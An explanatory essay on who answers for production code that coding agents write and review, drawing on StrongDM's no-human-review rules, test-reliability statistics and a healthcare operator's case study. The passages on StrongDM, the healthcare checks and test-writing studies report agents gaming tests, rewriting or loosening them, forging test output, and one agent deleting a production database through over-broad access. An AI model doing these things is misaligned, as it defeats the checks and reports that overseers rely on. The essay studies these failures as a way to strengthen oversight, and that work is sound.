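# Accountability and Audit for Production Software That Nobody at the Firm Can Read

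## How firms answer for their software, and what changes when nobody can read it

Production code is the software a firm runs its business on, as opposed to drafts and test versions. It processes payments, calculates wages and controls which employees can see which records. For most of the history of computing, people wrote this code, and a firm either employed some of them or bought the software from a firm that did. When the software went wrong, a customer, an auditor or a judge could ask for an explanation, and the firm could usually find somebody able to give one.

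Coding agents have loosened that arrangement. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, tests and changes software over many steps with little supervision. The operator (the firm or person that runs the software and depends on it) can now have working production code that none of its people wrote and, in some firms, none can inspect. Somebody still has to answer for that code when it pays the wrong person or leaks a customer's records.

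### One change, from request to incident report

Suppose the finance manager at an online shop wants a small change to the payment system, so that it pays refunds of up to $200 automatically and holds anything larger until a person has looked at it. She writes this down as a request, and anyone who later wants to know why she chose $200 should ask her.

A programmer finds the code that issues refunds and adds the limit. This small change involves a decision that the request left open. A customer who returns two $150 coats from one order could get two automatic refunds, or a single $300 refund that waits for a person to approve it. The programmer either asks the manager or picks an interpretation, and can explain afterwards what was decided and why.

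In code review, a second programmer then reads the proposed change before anyone accepts it. An investigator can ask the reviewer what they looked at and what they let pass. Next, in testing, somebody runs the new version on a copy of the system with refunds of $199, $200 and $201 and, if they thought of it, with the two coats. Whoever wrote the tests can explain why a case is missing. A person with authority to release software gives the sign-off, a recorded approval that lets the change go into production. Deployment replaces the running version and leaves a log of what went live and when. An operations engineer usually oversees it and can reverse it.

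After that, staff on call monitor the refund totals. If the firm starts losing money through refunds, they find the change that caused the loss, undo it, and write an incident report on what happened and what the firm will do about it. The engineer on call probably did not write the refund limit, but can look up who did and phone them.

Small firms often give several of these steps to one person, and plenty of firms skip some. Sign-off is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of the documentation and contract terms of coding agents, points out that an approval records that someone with authority acted, but not what that person understood. This was already true when people wrote all the code, but an investigator could make up for it by asking the approver, the reviewer or the author.

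### The same change with agents writing and reviewing

Now the finance manager types the same sentence into a coding agent. The agent finds the refund code, chooses an interpretation of the limit (per refund, say) without asking her, and makes the change. It also writes the tests, which may use the same interpretation. If they do, the two coats go through and every test passes. A second agent reviews the change, the first responds to its comments, and one of them merges the change (accepts it into the shared code).

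*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, built an internal product over five months with no hand-written code. The team, which grew from three engineers to seven, produced about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged changes. Agents wrote the product, the tests, the release tooling, the review comments and the monitoring dashboards. People could review a change but did not have to, and agents often merged their own. The engineers chose the work, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria, and checked the outcomes. The product was a trial with hundreds of users inside the company, much less critical than a payment system, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that the method carries over without similar investment in tooling. Agents can also take over sign-off. Farrag and Saber found that the documentation of Cursor, another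 coding tool, describes a product that automatically approves changes below a risk threshold that a person sets once.

If an investigator asks about the coats, the finance manager can explain her request, and whoever set up the agents can explain the settings that determine which changes must involve a person and which tests must pass. Nobody can explain how the request became code. A new agent can read the code and describe it, but only from the code itself and whatever logs somebody kept.

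The loss matters most after something breaks. LeadDev's *We're on call for code nobody wrote* (2026), an opinion piece for engineering managers, imagines an alarm in code that an agent generated four months earlier and that passed its automatic checks, with "no author to page, no reviewer who saw it". The piece goes too far when it says such code has no written history. Lopopolo's team stored its plans and decision logs alongside the code, which is probably more than many human teams do. But even if an investigator finds the per-refund reading in a log, they won't find anyone who accepted it, because nobody at the shop knew there was a choice.

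### No skill, or no time

A firm can lose the ability to read its code because nobody there can program, or because agents produce more of it than its programmers have hours to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes both conditions; its own case is a healthcare platform whose operator has no training in software. A firm with no programmers can hire one for a week to read the refund code. If a firm has programmers but too much code, they can read the faulty part after a failure and work out what happened, but they have no good way of knowing beforehand which parts to read. Lopopolo's figure of a million lines in five months works out to roughly 1,300 to 3,100 lines for each engineer to read per working day, depending on whether one divides by seven engineers or three, and it excludes everything the agents wrote and later replaced.

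Feng, Damevski and Santos (2026), in *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, distinguish access to software production from control over it, meaning the capacity to inspect, evaluate, maintain and govern the result. Their argument is based on a single expert panel, but the distinction is useful here because most of the available figures measure access.

Nobody appears to have counted the firms that run on code their own people cannot read, so the 2026 evidence is indirect. The largest source on missing coding skill is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached a verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. A session counted as a verified success if an automated classifier judged that the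 user's goal was met and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and only 20% of those on how to do it. People outside software can evidently get working code, though Anthropic could not observe whether anyone went on to use it.

Gillespie (2026), in *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*, reports on a survey for the software company Zapier of 818 US workers who had built or deployed a work tool with AI in the previous year. A third had neither studied programming at college nor worked as developers. Of that third, 56% made tools for customers or the public, and 54% said that most or all of their tools were still in use. Zapier sells products to such people. The survey also screened out everyone who had built nothing, so the one-third figure is a share of builders and doesn't show how many firms are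 involved.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of "non-developers" using Codex in organisations grew 189-fold between August 2025 and June 2026. That figure needs care because the underlying paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), sorted users by the tasks they requested rather than by job. Its non-developers therefore include programmers who mostly draft memos and exclude accountants who mostly build software. A more useful figure from OpenAI is that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what its own business staff did with Codex.

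AI laboratories report large volumes of machine-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. It also says the typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024, though the company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review has become a bottleneck there, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated three quarters of its new code, according to 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*. The two conditions can also occur together in one firm. Emma Tang, who heads a data platform team at OpenAI, told the technology publication Every that proposed changes had risen five- to tenfold in a year. She said her team inherits some of this code from colleagues who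 do not know the system they are programming and often cannot help when their code breaks.

Those figures concern who writes the code. Whether people read it is harder to establish, and the studies disagree. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports much less human review. It found a recorded review for 71% of agent-written changes, but more than half of those had been reviewed only by agents, which leaves roughly 30% with any recorded human review. Part of the gap must come from how the studies count reviews. People can inspect a change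 without leaving a comment, and Agarwal and colleagues found that their comparison with human-written changes could reverse depending on whether they counted the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer.

Neither study looks inside firms, and the evidence on what happens there comes mostly from vendors. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, based its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) on an October 2025 survey of 1,149 people in technology jobs. Only 48% of developers said they always verified AI-written code before committing it. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from its customers' developers, reports a 31% increase in changes merged without any review. A few firms have deliberately stopped reading code. StrongDM, a software company, forbids human code review, a practice whose result the investment firm Heavybit names in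 its essay *Write-Only Code*. The essay expects firms to reduce the share of code that people read, but holds that someone must still answer for incidents.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Writers on governance often use the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. As Farrag and Saber summarise it, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At the shop, the payments team might be the actor and the finance director the forum, or the whole firm might answer to its bank, a regulator or a court. An owner who is willing to accept any punishment but cannot explain the refunds has met only part of the duty.

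Moral responsibility depends on whether it is fair to blame someone for an outcome, which normally requires that they could foresee and control it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on a party that did nothing blameworthy. The shop might have to compensate a customer for a refund it wrongly withheld even if nobody there was at fault.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". When an operator cannot fully predict what a system will do, the usual conditions for holding a person responsible are not met, and the machine cannot bear the responsibility either. The two coats are a small example, since the manager did not foresee the double refund and blaming the agent makes no sense.

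M. C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She uses it for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. At the shop, that would be the employee who clicked "approve" on a change they could not read. A firm trying to close Matthias's gap can produce this result by requiring a named person to sign off on every change without giving that person any way to judge it.

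### Nobody reads machine code either

An obvious objection to these concerns is that firms have run on unread code for decades. Programmers write in languages such as Java or C, a program called a compiler translates their text into instructions for the processor, and almost nobody reads those instructions.

Ferris and Bonilla take the comparison seriously and trace how compilers earned that trust after FORTRAN, an early programming language, replaced much hand-written machine code in the 1950s. Engineers built conformance suites, which are fixed collections of test programs that check whether a compiler follows the rules of its language. Researchers later devised ways to check each translation against its original. They then developed verified compilers, which come with a mathematical proof that the translated program behaves as the source text requires. Other researchers ran random programs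 through several compilers and looked for differences in the results.

Each of these methods requires a source text with an exact meaning, so that somebody can check the output against it. The instruction "Pay refunds of up to $200 automatically" has no exact meaning, as the coats example shows. Coding agents have to infer what the user wanted, and Ferris and Bonilla add that they act in environments that change as they work and may modify their own tests. An agent that fails the two-coats test might rewrite the test, which a compiler cannot do to its conformance suite. A firm that ignores its machine code also still has source text that its programmers can read, but when agents write the source, the version meant for people is the one that goes unread.

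The precedent does show that assurance can move away from direct inspection, but the move took a long time. Ferris and Bonilla cite a 1957 paper on FORTRAN and a 2009 paper on a verified compiler, while Claude Code first appeared in February 2025.

Managers have always relied on code they could not read. The finance manager at the shop never looked at the payment system's source and didn't need to. She could ask a programmer who could read it to explain the refund limit, and she could check the answer with a colleague. The firm could also dismiss the programmer. In the shop that runs on agents, she has no employee who can read the code.

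## StrongDM: a firm that forbids human code review

StrongDM sells software that controls who may access a company's other systems. The engineers on its three-person AI team know how to read code, but on 6 February 2026 they published two rules of their own that forbid humans from writing code or reviewing it.

Justin McCarthy, who co-founded StrongDM and was its chief technology officer, traces the rules to late 2024 in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026). He writes that until then, a model that kept working on a program piled up errors until the program collapsed, but that with the version of Claude Anthropic released in October 2024, long runs began to improve programs instead. In July 2025 he formed the AI team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan, and they banned hand-written code on the first day.

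*The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) describes a scale for AI-assisted programming that the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro modelled on the levels of driving automation. At level 0, the model completes lines or supplies snippets. At levels 1 and 2, it writes larger pieces, and a person still reviews all of them. At level 3, reviewing becomes the person's full-time job. At level 4, the person works more like a manager and settles specifications (statements of what the software must do) and plans with agents that do the rest. Level 5 is the "dark factory", named after plants where robots work with the lights off. Agents turn specifications into software, and nobody looks at the code. In January 2026, Shapiro knew of only a handful of people working this way, all in teams of fewer than five.

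### Moving the tests out of the agents' reach

The team made little progress until it added tests, and the agents soon found ways around them. McCarthy's example is the instruction "return true". Suppose the online shop's payment system contains a function that decides whether to pay a refund automatically, and its only test expects "true" for a $150 refund. An agent can pass that test with a function that always answers "true", even for a refund of $50,000. A second test that expects "false" for a $300 refund would catch this, but the agent could then write code that recognises those two amounts. It could also change the tests, because they are in the code base it is working on. Chauhan warns in *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), on navan.dev, that an agent may report a task as finished and forge the test output.

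The team's answer was the scenario test, which describes something a user does and is run from start to finish to judge the software from the outside. For StrongDM's kind of product, a scenario might involve a new accountant who asks for access to a budget spreadsheet, gets it once her manager approves, and loses it when she leaves the firm. The team often keeps its scenarios outside the code base, where the coding agents cannot see them. The agents then can't tailor their code to the scenarios, so their best way to pass is to write software that works.

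StrongDM's *The Principles* describes development as a loop. It starts from a "seed", which can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing code base. Agents write software from the seed, simulated users take it through the scenarios, and a model judges the results. The agents then receive feedback and try again until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing. StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the code to the weights of a neural network, which engineers also judge by the network's output because they can't usefully read the weights themselves.

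The team measures success by "satisfaction", the share of observed scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user. It stopped using a plain pass or fail because much of its software contains AI agents, so the same request can produce different results. If 1,000 scenarios run three times each and 2,997 runs go well, satisfaction is 99.9%. The three bad runs may be unrelated, or they may all come from the scenario in which a dismissed employee should lose access. In the second case, the product has a serious security flaw even though satisfaction is still 99.9%. Anyone who relies on the figure also needs to see the results for each scenario.

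StrongDM's software has to work with outside services such as Okta, which manages company logins, and Slack, a chat service. Thousands of simulated users would quickly hit those services' usage limits or set off their abuse detection, so the team had agents build working replicas of Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, understood that the agents worked from each service's public documentation, as he writes in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code* (Willison, 2026). Taylor added that he used popular client libraries (ready-made code for connecting to a service) as the standard, so that a library written for the real Okta should also work with the replica. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team compares each replica with the live service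 until it stops finding differences. It can then run thousands of scenarios an hour, rehearse failures that would be too dangerous on the real service, and replay any run under the same conditions. Chauhan admits that a replica can slowly drift away from the service it copies.

StrongDM compares its hidden scenarios to the data that machine-learning developers hold back for a final check. If developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on those data, they gradually fit the model to them and the check loses its value. A loop that runs until the hidden scenarios pass carries the same risk, even if no agent ever reads a scenario, because the agents learn from the feedback what went wrong. A firm copying the method should keep some scenarios out of the loop and use them once, before release.

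### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Suppose the shop's refund software completes 3,000 fresh scenario runs without a failure, which would take perhaps an hour at StrongDM's pace. If the software fails on a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^3,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer.

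The true failure rate may be far lower, even zero, but the runs can't show that. A firm that makes a million payments a day could have 1,000 of them fail and still be within the bound. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs, or about six weeks at 3,000 an hour. Strictly speaking, each change to the software also restarts the count, and agents may change it dozens of times a day.

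Independence is hard to achieve too. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the software behaves the same way every time, the shop has only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the scenarios resemble real use. If no scenario includes the two coats, no number of runs will reveal what the software does with them. This assumption is harder to meet for security software, because attackers don't behave like a random sample of users. A flaw that affects one request in ten million will probably never appear in testing, but an attacker who finds it can send that request every time. StrongDM lists adversarial use among the inputs to its loop, which should uncover some of these flaws but gives no failure rate for the ones it misses. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked by computer, that a program or a model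 of it meets its specification. It can cover inputs that nobody tried.

### The case for not reading

An outsider can repeat a scenario run to check its result, but can't rerun a human reviewer's approval. Human code review also doesn't produce a failure rate. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to an aggressive outside testing team, which he calls expensive but highly effective in traditional software development.

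In *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026), Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes about software engineering, at first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct. He then reminded himself that programmers misread code all the time and that even careful reviews miss faults. He argues that an automated process needs to be better than the human one, but not perfect. He sees no inherent barrier to agents meeting that standard, though he doesn't claim they have already met it.

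Other teams have had some success with similar methods. The OpenAI team that built a product with no hand-written code made human review optional, where StrongDM forbids it, though ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, a second-hand account, reports that the team also adopted "zero human code reviews". Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. But the agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code base, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their standards down as mechanical rules and set agents to look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well such a code base will hold together over years.

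*What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (Accidentally in Code, 2026) describes a smaller case, a team that merged 31 changes in April 2026 and 931 in November. The team shipped eight urgent fixes in August, seven of them for defects, and four in November, one of them for a defect. Two people are unlikely to have read 30 changes a day closely, yet the product evidently kept working. The count of urgent fixes, though, misses faults that nobody has noticed or that could wait. The team pays more for its automated checks than for its AI.

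The best-known convert is Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write code that other people can read. On 23 July 2026 he announced, in a post that Seemann quotes, that he read none of the code his agents wrote, because that was the only way to benefit from their speed. He relied on a "gauntlet" of checks, including mutation testing, in which a tool plants small faults in the code and checks whether the tests fail. This would quickly expose a test that "return true" can pass. Kindel, who started programming in 1981, thought Martin was entirely right (*No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, 2026).

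Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, collects Martin's posts from August, when he barely looked at the code but told others to read their agents' audit reports very carefully, especially the parts about what the agents had not done. By the autumn he had changed his mind about his harness, the set of checks that in July had been his whole reason for trusting code he had not read. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, wrote in September that "Uncle Bob's harness is obviated", and Seemann wrote in October that Martin had "walked back on his harness use". Neither reports that Martin went back to reading code. If Fowler's word is accurate, Martin came to think the harness unnecessary.

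McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage still has room to improve. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and says the method interests him much less at that price. A firm that stops reading code without paying for the testing gets none of the assurance described above.

### When models write the code and also judge it

At StrongDM, models both write the code and evaluate whether the result would satisfy the user. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the models writing the code and those testing it may share blind spots. A human tester is useful because they bring different assumptions from the author's and make different mistakes. When models do both jobs, that difference shrinks, and on this argument more varied tests can't fully restore it.

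At the shop, a judging model that applied the $200 limit to each refund separately, as the coding agent did, would mark the refunds for the two coats as satisfactory. The shop could repeat the run 3,000 times and record a success each time.

If the judge notices four out of five failures, at random, the bound from the earlier calculation rises only from 0.1% to 0.125%, or 1,250 failures a day. But if the judge never notices failures of a particular kind, the runs put no limit on failures of that kind. It therefore matters whether the judge misses the same things as the author. The Stanford commentary argues this point from principle and does not measure how often models make the same mistakes. Martin found that an agent auditing finished work often turned up things to fix, so models do catch some of each other's errors, and their own. He also found that the work almost always passed a second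 audit, either because the faults were gone or because the auditor could not see those that remained.

StrongDM could reduce the overlap by using models from different companies, and has at times done so. StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a running log of which model does which job, shows that in February an OpenAI model wrote the code and Anthropic's Opus criticised it. In June the team made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 its default for code and also used it to review security and run quality checks. By late September Opus was doing the security review. According to the log, the team chose models for performance and cost, so the separation seems to be a by-product rather than a rule. The problem will probably spread as automated review becomes an ordinary product. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents in November.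 A firm that uses them and also writes its code with Claude will have one company's models writing and reviewing its code.

The Stanford commentary goes too far when it says that no human wrote the tests. StrongDM says that people define what a system should do and which scenarios it must handle, and the commentary itself describes engineers who curate those scenarios. After a wrong refund, an investigator could therefore ask whoever approved the scenarios why none of them included two items from one order. Chauhan accepts this when he writes that engineers are still "on the hook for what ships", only one layer up. The investigator might also find when an agent chose its interpretation, because the team built CXDB, which stores agents' conversations and tool results in a form nobody can alter.

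An auditor would have a harder time. In the commentary's example, a customer asks how a vendor built its product and is told that agents wrote it, other agents tested it against replicas, and the satisfaction score was above the threshold. No standard sets how high that score must be, and McCarthy's post gives no score for any product. The vendor's contract probably disclaims liability in the same words as before. The larger risk, according to the commentary, is that when unread code fails nobody will know how to repair it, because people will have lost the skill. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, also expects people who stop reading their software's code to stop understanding it. A month later, in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), he advised continuing to review code selectively, for instance where automated checks tend to fail.

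Chauhan's advice from May 2026 is closer to this than one would expect from the February rules. He prefers to let routine work through unattended and hold risky work for a person. He also wants each proposed change to come with its plan, a failing run from before the change, a passing run from after it, the changed code, and a note of what is still uncertain.

### One team's projects, and a change of owner

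The rules seem to have covered the AI team's own projects and not the access-control product that StrongDM was known for. The company presented the method as the work of its "AI Lab". StrongDM's *Factory* lists CXDB, StrongDM ID and a coding agent called Attractor among the things the team built, but not the main product. Chauhan recalls that when his team presented its methods to StrongDM's other engineers, their first question was how any of this would apply to "our main monorepo", the shared repository that holds the company's principal code. Their question suggests that the rules did not already cover that code.

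The case is therefore narrower than the headline suggests, but it still matters. StrongDM ID is an identity platform that handles logins and sharing permissions, and the company promoted it to other organisations as a way to link every AI agent to a human sponsor. Willison also saw the team building software to manage user permissions across several connected services, and said security software was the last place he would expect unreviewed code. There is no public figure for how many customers came to depend on any of this software.

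StrongDM was already being sold when the rules appeared. Delinea (2026), a larger seller of access-control software, had announced on 15 January that it would buy the company, and *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) reported the deal complete on 5 March. The team's website stayed up after the sale, and a new entry was added to its model log as late as 28 September. That suggests somebody still works this way, but Delinea does not appear to have said whether it has kept the ban on human review or extended it to other products.

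According to his conference biography on Sched, McCarthy is StrongDM's former technology chief and the founder of Diffusion, which builds software factories for "high-consequence settings". A company of that name, very probably his, offers to help large organisations build their own software factories. It promises them "clear ownership" and "risk controls", and its description of the service does not mention a ban on human review.

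## A healthcare platform run by someone who cannot program

The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's October 2026 case study has no formal training in software engineering. She used coding agents to build and run a platform that she could not have written herself. Unlike StrongDM's engineers, who chose not to read their agents' code, she could not read it. The platform supports the business side of a healthcare practice, including notes, scheduling and payroll, and also handles access control, backups and audits in the background.

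The researchers interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and reviewed six months of project records, including decision logs, incident records and lists of checks. Where they could, they compared her account with the records. The study covers one operator and one platform, and her way of working kept changing, so it can't show that her method led to fewer defects than another would have. She had also created the supervision she was describing, which gave her a reason to see it favourably. Her account is probably most reliable where it describes failures, since they count against the system she built.

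### From request to production

The main coding agent began each session with no memory of the last one, so it could apply a lesson only if somebody had written it down. It first re-read a rulebook, the current lists of tasks and issues, and instructions for recurring jobs. The operator then described the feature she wanted, and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach before it wrote any code.

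The change had to pass the project's tests. A separate agent then reviewed it without seeing the conversation in which the first agent had built it. Next, the change went to private staging, a copy of the system where the operator could try it. It reached production only after she signed off.

She could also start new agents to audit wider parts of the system for problems that the everyday reviews had missed. For difficult decisions she had a "council" of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which answered the same brief without seeing one another's answers. Each recommended an option and gave its reasons and the risks, and she decided. The builder and the reviewing agents, however, were all Claude models, so they may have shared blind spots, as at StrongDM.

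All of this grew out of failures, and she designed none of it in advance. When she and the agents confirmed a fault, the main agent fixed it, looked for similar faults elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a regression test, which fails if the fault comes back. Agents could also propose a lesson for later sessions.

### What she kept for herself

Ferris and Bonilla found that she delegated the building and much of the technical review but kept the decisions with lasting effects. She decided which changes entered production. She also decided which lessons became permanent, and these influenced every later session. Agents could work with the code, test data and staging, but the system's design and file permissions kept them from reaching production data.

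That last restriction is the strongest of her controls, because it works even when she misjudges a change. The startup PocketOS lacked it in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted its production database. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, access tokens with broad permissions let the agent get from staging to production, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the hosting company later recovered the data. *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story* (Brunner, 2026) describes a medical practice that had a coding agent build a patient management system, imported all its patient data and put the system on the internet.

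If the healthcare platform paid somebody the wrong wage, the operator couldn't explain the code, but she could tell an investigator what she had requested, what she had tried in staging and why she had approved the change. She is in a better position than an employee who has to click "approve" on other people's changes, because she also decides what the agents may do and can refuse anything she isn't satisfied with.

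Her approval was best informed when she could see the result herself. A person can log in to staging as a receptionist and check that the payroll page won't open. But she could not tell by using the platform whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. She depended on other software for those things, which is where the failures in the study occurred.

### Four ways the checks failed

Several backup monitors checked only that steps in the backup process had happened, not that a usable backup existed. Such a monitor might confirm that the nightly job started and that a file arrived in storage, even if the file is empty or nobody has the key to decrypt it. The convincing check is to restore the backup on a spare machine and look for yesterday's records.

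The HIPAA Security Rule, part of US health-privacy law, also requires healthcare organisations to have procedures for maintaining "retrievable exact copies" of electronic patient data and for periodically testing their contingency plans, according to UConn's *Business Continuity Disaster Recovery* (2024). Ferris and Bonilla did not assess whether the platform complied. A proposed revision of the rule would add backup, recovery and testing requirements, according to Higgins and Hafkey's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*.

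In another incident, an audit stopped running without reporting a failure. On a screen that lists only problems, an audit that doesn't run looks the same as one that finds none.

A third error was in a report that calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. Suppose 100 checks are due, 80 return a result and 78 of those pass. Dividing by 80 gives a pass rate of 97.5%, and dividing by 100 gives 78%. The true rate could be anywhere from 78% to 98%, because the 20 missing checks might all have failed or all have passed. The report's method assumes that they would have passed as often as the others. They may well have done worse, since a check can return no result because the thing it examines is broken. The method can therefore give a higher pass rate when more things break. If the two failing checks crash as well, 78 out of 78 pass and the report shows 100%. A more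 useful report would give three numbers: 78 passed, 2 failed and 20 missing.

In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted operations. Ferris and Bonilla write that in each of their incidents a reassuring signal supported a stronger claim than the evidence justified, but this one seems to have been a false alarm. The error did damage because the monitor could attempt repairs without waiting for a person. The operator had presumably approved the monitor when it went live, and that one approval covered every repair it attempted.

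### Four questions to ask of any check

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents, which can be put as questions about any check. Does it measure the intended outcome, or only something easier? Is there evidence that it ran? Do missing or empty results stay visible? Is its authority limited enough that a wrong result can't immediately cause harm?

A person can ask all four questions without knowing how to program, and companies full of programmers have got them wrong. GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost data on 31 January 2017 when an engineer accidentally wiped its main database. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) recounts that staff looked for the daily backups and found the storage empty. The backup program was too old for the database and had been stopping with an error. It sent emails about the error, but the receiving server rejected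 them because they weren't properly authenticated. GitLab lost about six hours of data, and would have lost almost 24 if an engineer hadn't copied the database that afternoon for another purpose.

GitLab's engineers could read every line of the script, but nobody had a reason to look. The company concluded that it had not tested its backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. That suggests a fifth question, about whose job it is to ask the other four. At the healthcare platform, it is at least clear whose job that is.

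Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a much larger version of the repair problem in October 2025. During an outage, one of its systems ran health checks on new machines before their network settings had fully arrived. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that healthy machines therefore failed the checks, and an automatic failover took working capacity out of service. Engineers restored the capacity by switching the failover off. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer (a system that spreads traffic across machines) can remove after failed health checks. The checks can still be wrong, but a wrong result does less damage. A small practice could similarly let a monitor restart a job once and then require it to alert a person.

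These questions are hard for the operator to answer. If she asks an agent whether the audit ran and the agent says yes, she has another report to check. Ferris and Bonilla argue more generally that adding a reviewer moves part of the oversight problem, because the operator must then judge what the reviewer observed and what its findings can support. She can be more confident when she can inspect the evidence herself, for example by opening a restored copy of the schedule and comparing it with the original.

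### Putting the fault back

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told the researchers. She recreated the failure that a test was supposed to catch and confirmed that the test then failed. At the online shop, this would mean starting with a payment system that correctly holds the refund for the two coats, restoring the old per-refund reading of the limit, and rerunning the test. If the test still passed, it would be useless for detecting that error.

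The method is related to the mutation testing in Martin's gauntlet, but it recreates particular failures that matter to the operator. She could use the result without understanding the test's code, as long as she knew that the test passed on the working system and failed on the broken one, and was sure that the fault was really back.

Agents often write tests that would not pass this check. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 90 test-writing tasks and ran the resulting tests twice, first on working code and then with the relevant code replaced by a stub that did nothing. Good tests should pass the first time and fail the second. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 running in Codex, met all the requirements, which also included covering the cases the task called for, in 44% of attempts. In one task, GPT-5.4 tested a function that handles incoming mail, but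 it chose messages that had already been seen, so the correct answer was zero and a stub containing only "return 0" passed. Each Claude Opus release in the study did better than the one before, so newer models probably do better.

A test can also do harm by treating a fault as the correct behaviour. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 real changes to three open-source projects and planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, write tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and so revealed the fault. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both. Ordinary tools keep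 only tests that pass on the current code, so they would have discarded the tests that revealed the fault.

These percentages apply to faults selected because they were hard to catch, so they aren't failure rates for AI-written tests in general. But the mechanism closely fits the refund example. If the agent's test expects two automatic payments for the coats, it will fail when somebody corrects the limit, and the shop will have to work out whether the code or the test is wrong. In the study, between 83% and 91% of such tests still expected the faulty result at the end of the project history studied.

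Her method deals with both problems for a failure the operator already knows about, since the test has to pass on the corrected system and fail when the fault returns. It doesn't cover failures nobody has thought of. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) points out that some planted faults change nothing observable, so a test should keep passing. Somebody who can't read the code will struggle to tell such a harmless change from a fault the test missed. Recreating a failure that has already caused visible trouble largely avoids this difficulty.

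A firm that relies on fault-seeding needs to repeat it after agents change the tests, even if an earlier trial succeeded. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) found that coding agents may loosen or drop a test's conditions to get it to pass.

### A comparison with outside security lists

Ferris and Bonilla also asked whether the checks that had accumulated through incidents and reviews covered the problems security specialists worry about. They compared the checks with four references that the project had not used: two top-ten lists from the security foundation OWASP, one for web applications and one for the interfaces that connect programs; the CWE Top 25, a list of dangerous software weaknesses; and the relevant provisions of the HIPAA Security Rule. Existing checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%.

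That is a respectable result for an operator without software training. But the lists are public, and the models may have learned them in training, so the overlap doesn't show that the operator's process found these risks independently.

It also does not show that the platform is secure, as Ferris and Bonilla say. The count gives every item the same weight, although a single gap in the rules on who can open patient files could matter more than several others together. "Covered" also means only that a check existed, which was true of the backup monitors and of the audit that had stopped running. A more demanding comparison would recreate a fault for each of the 69 items, where possible, and count how many checks fail.

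## Amazon's sign-off rule and what human reviewers catch

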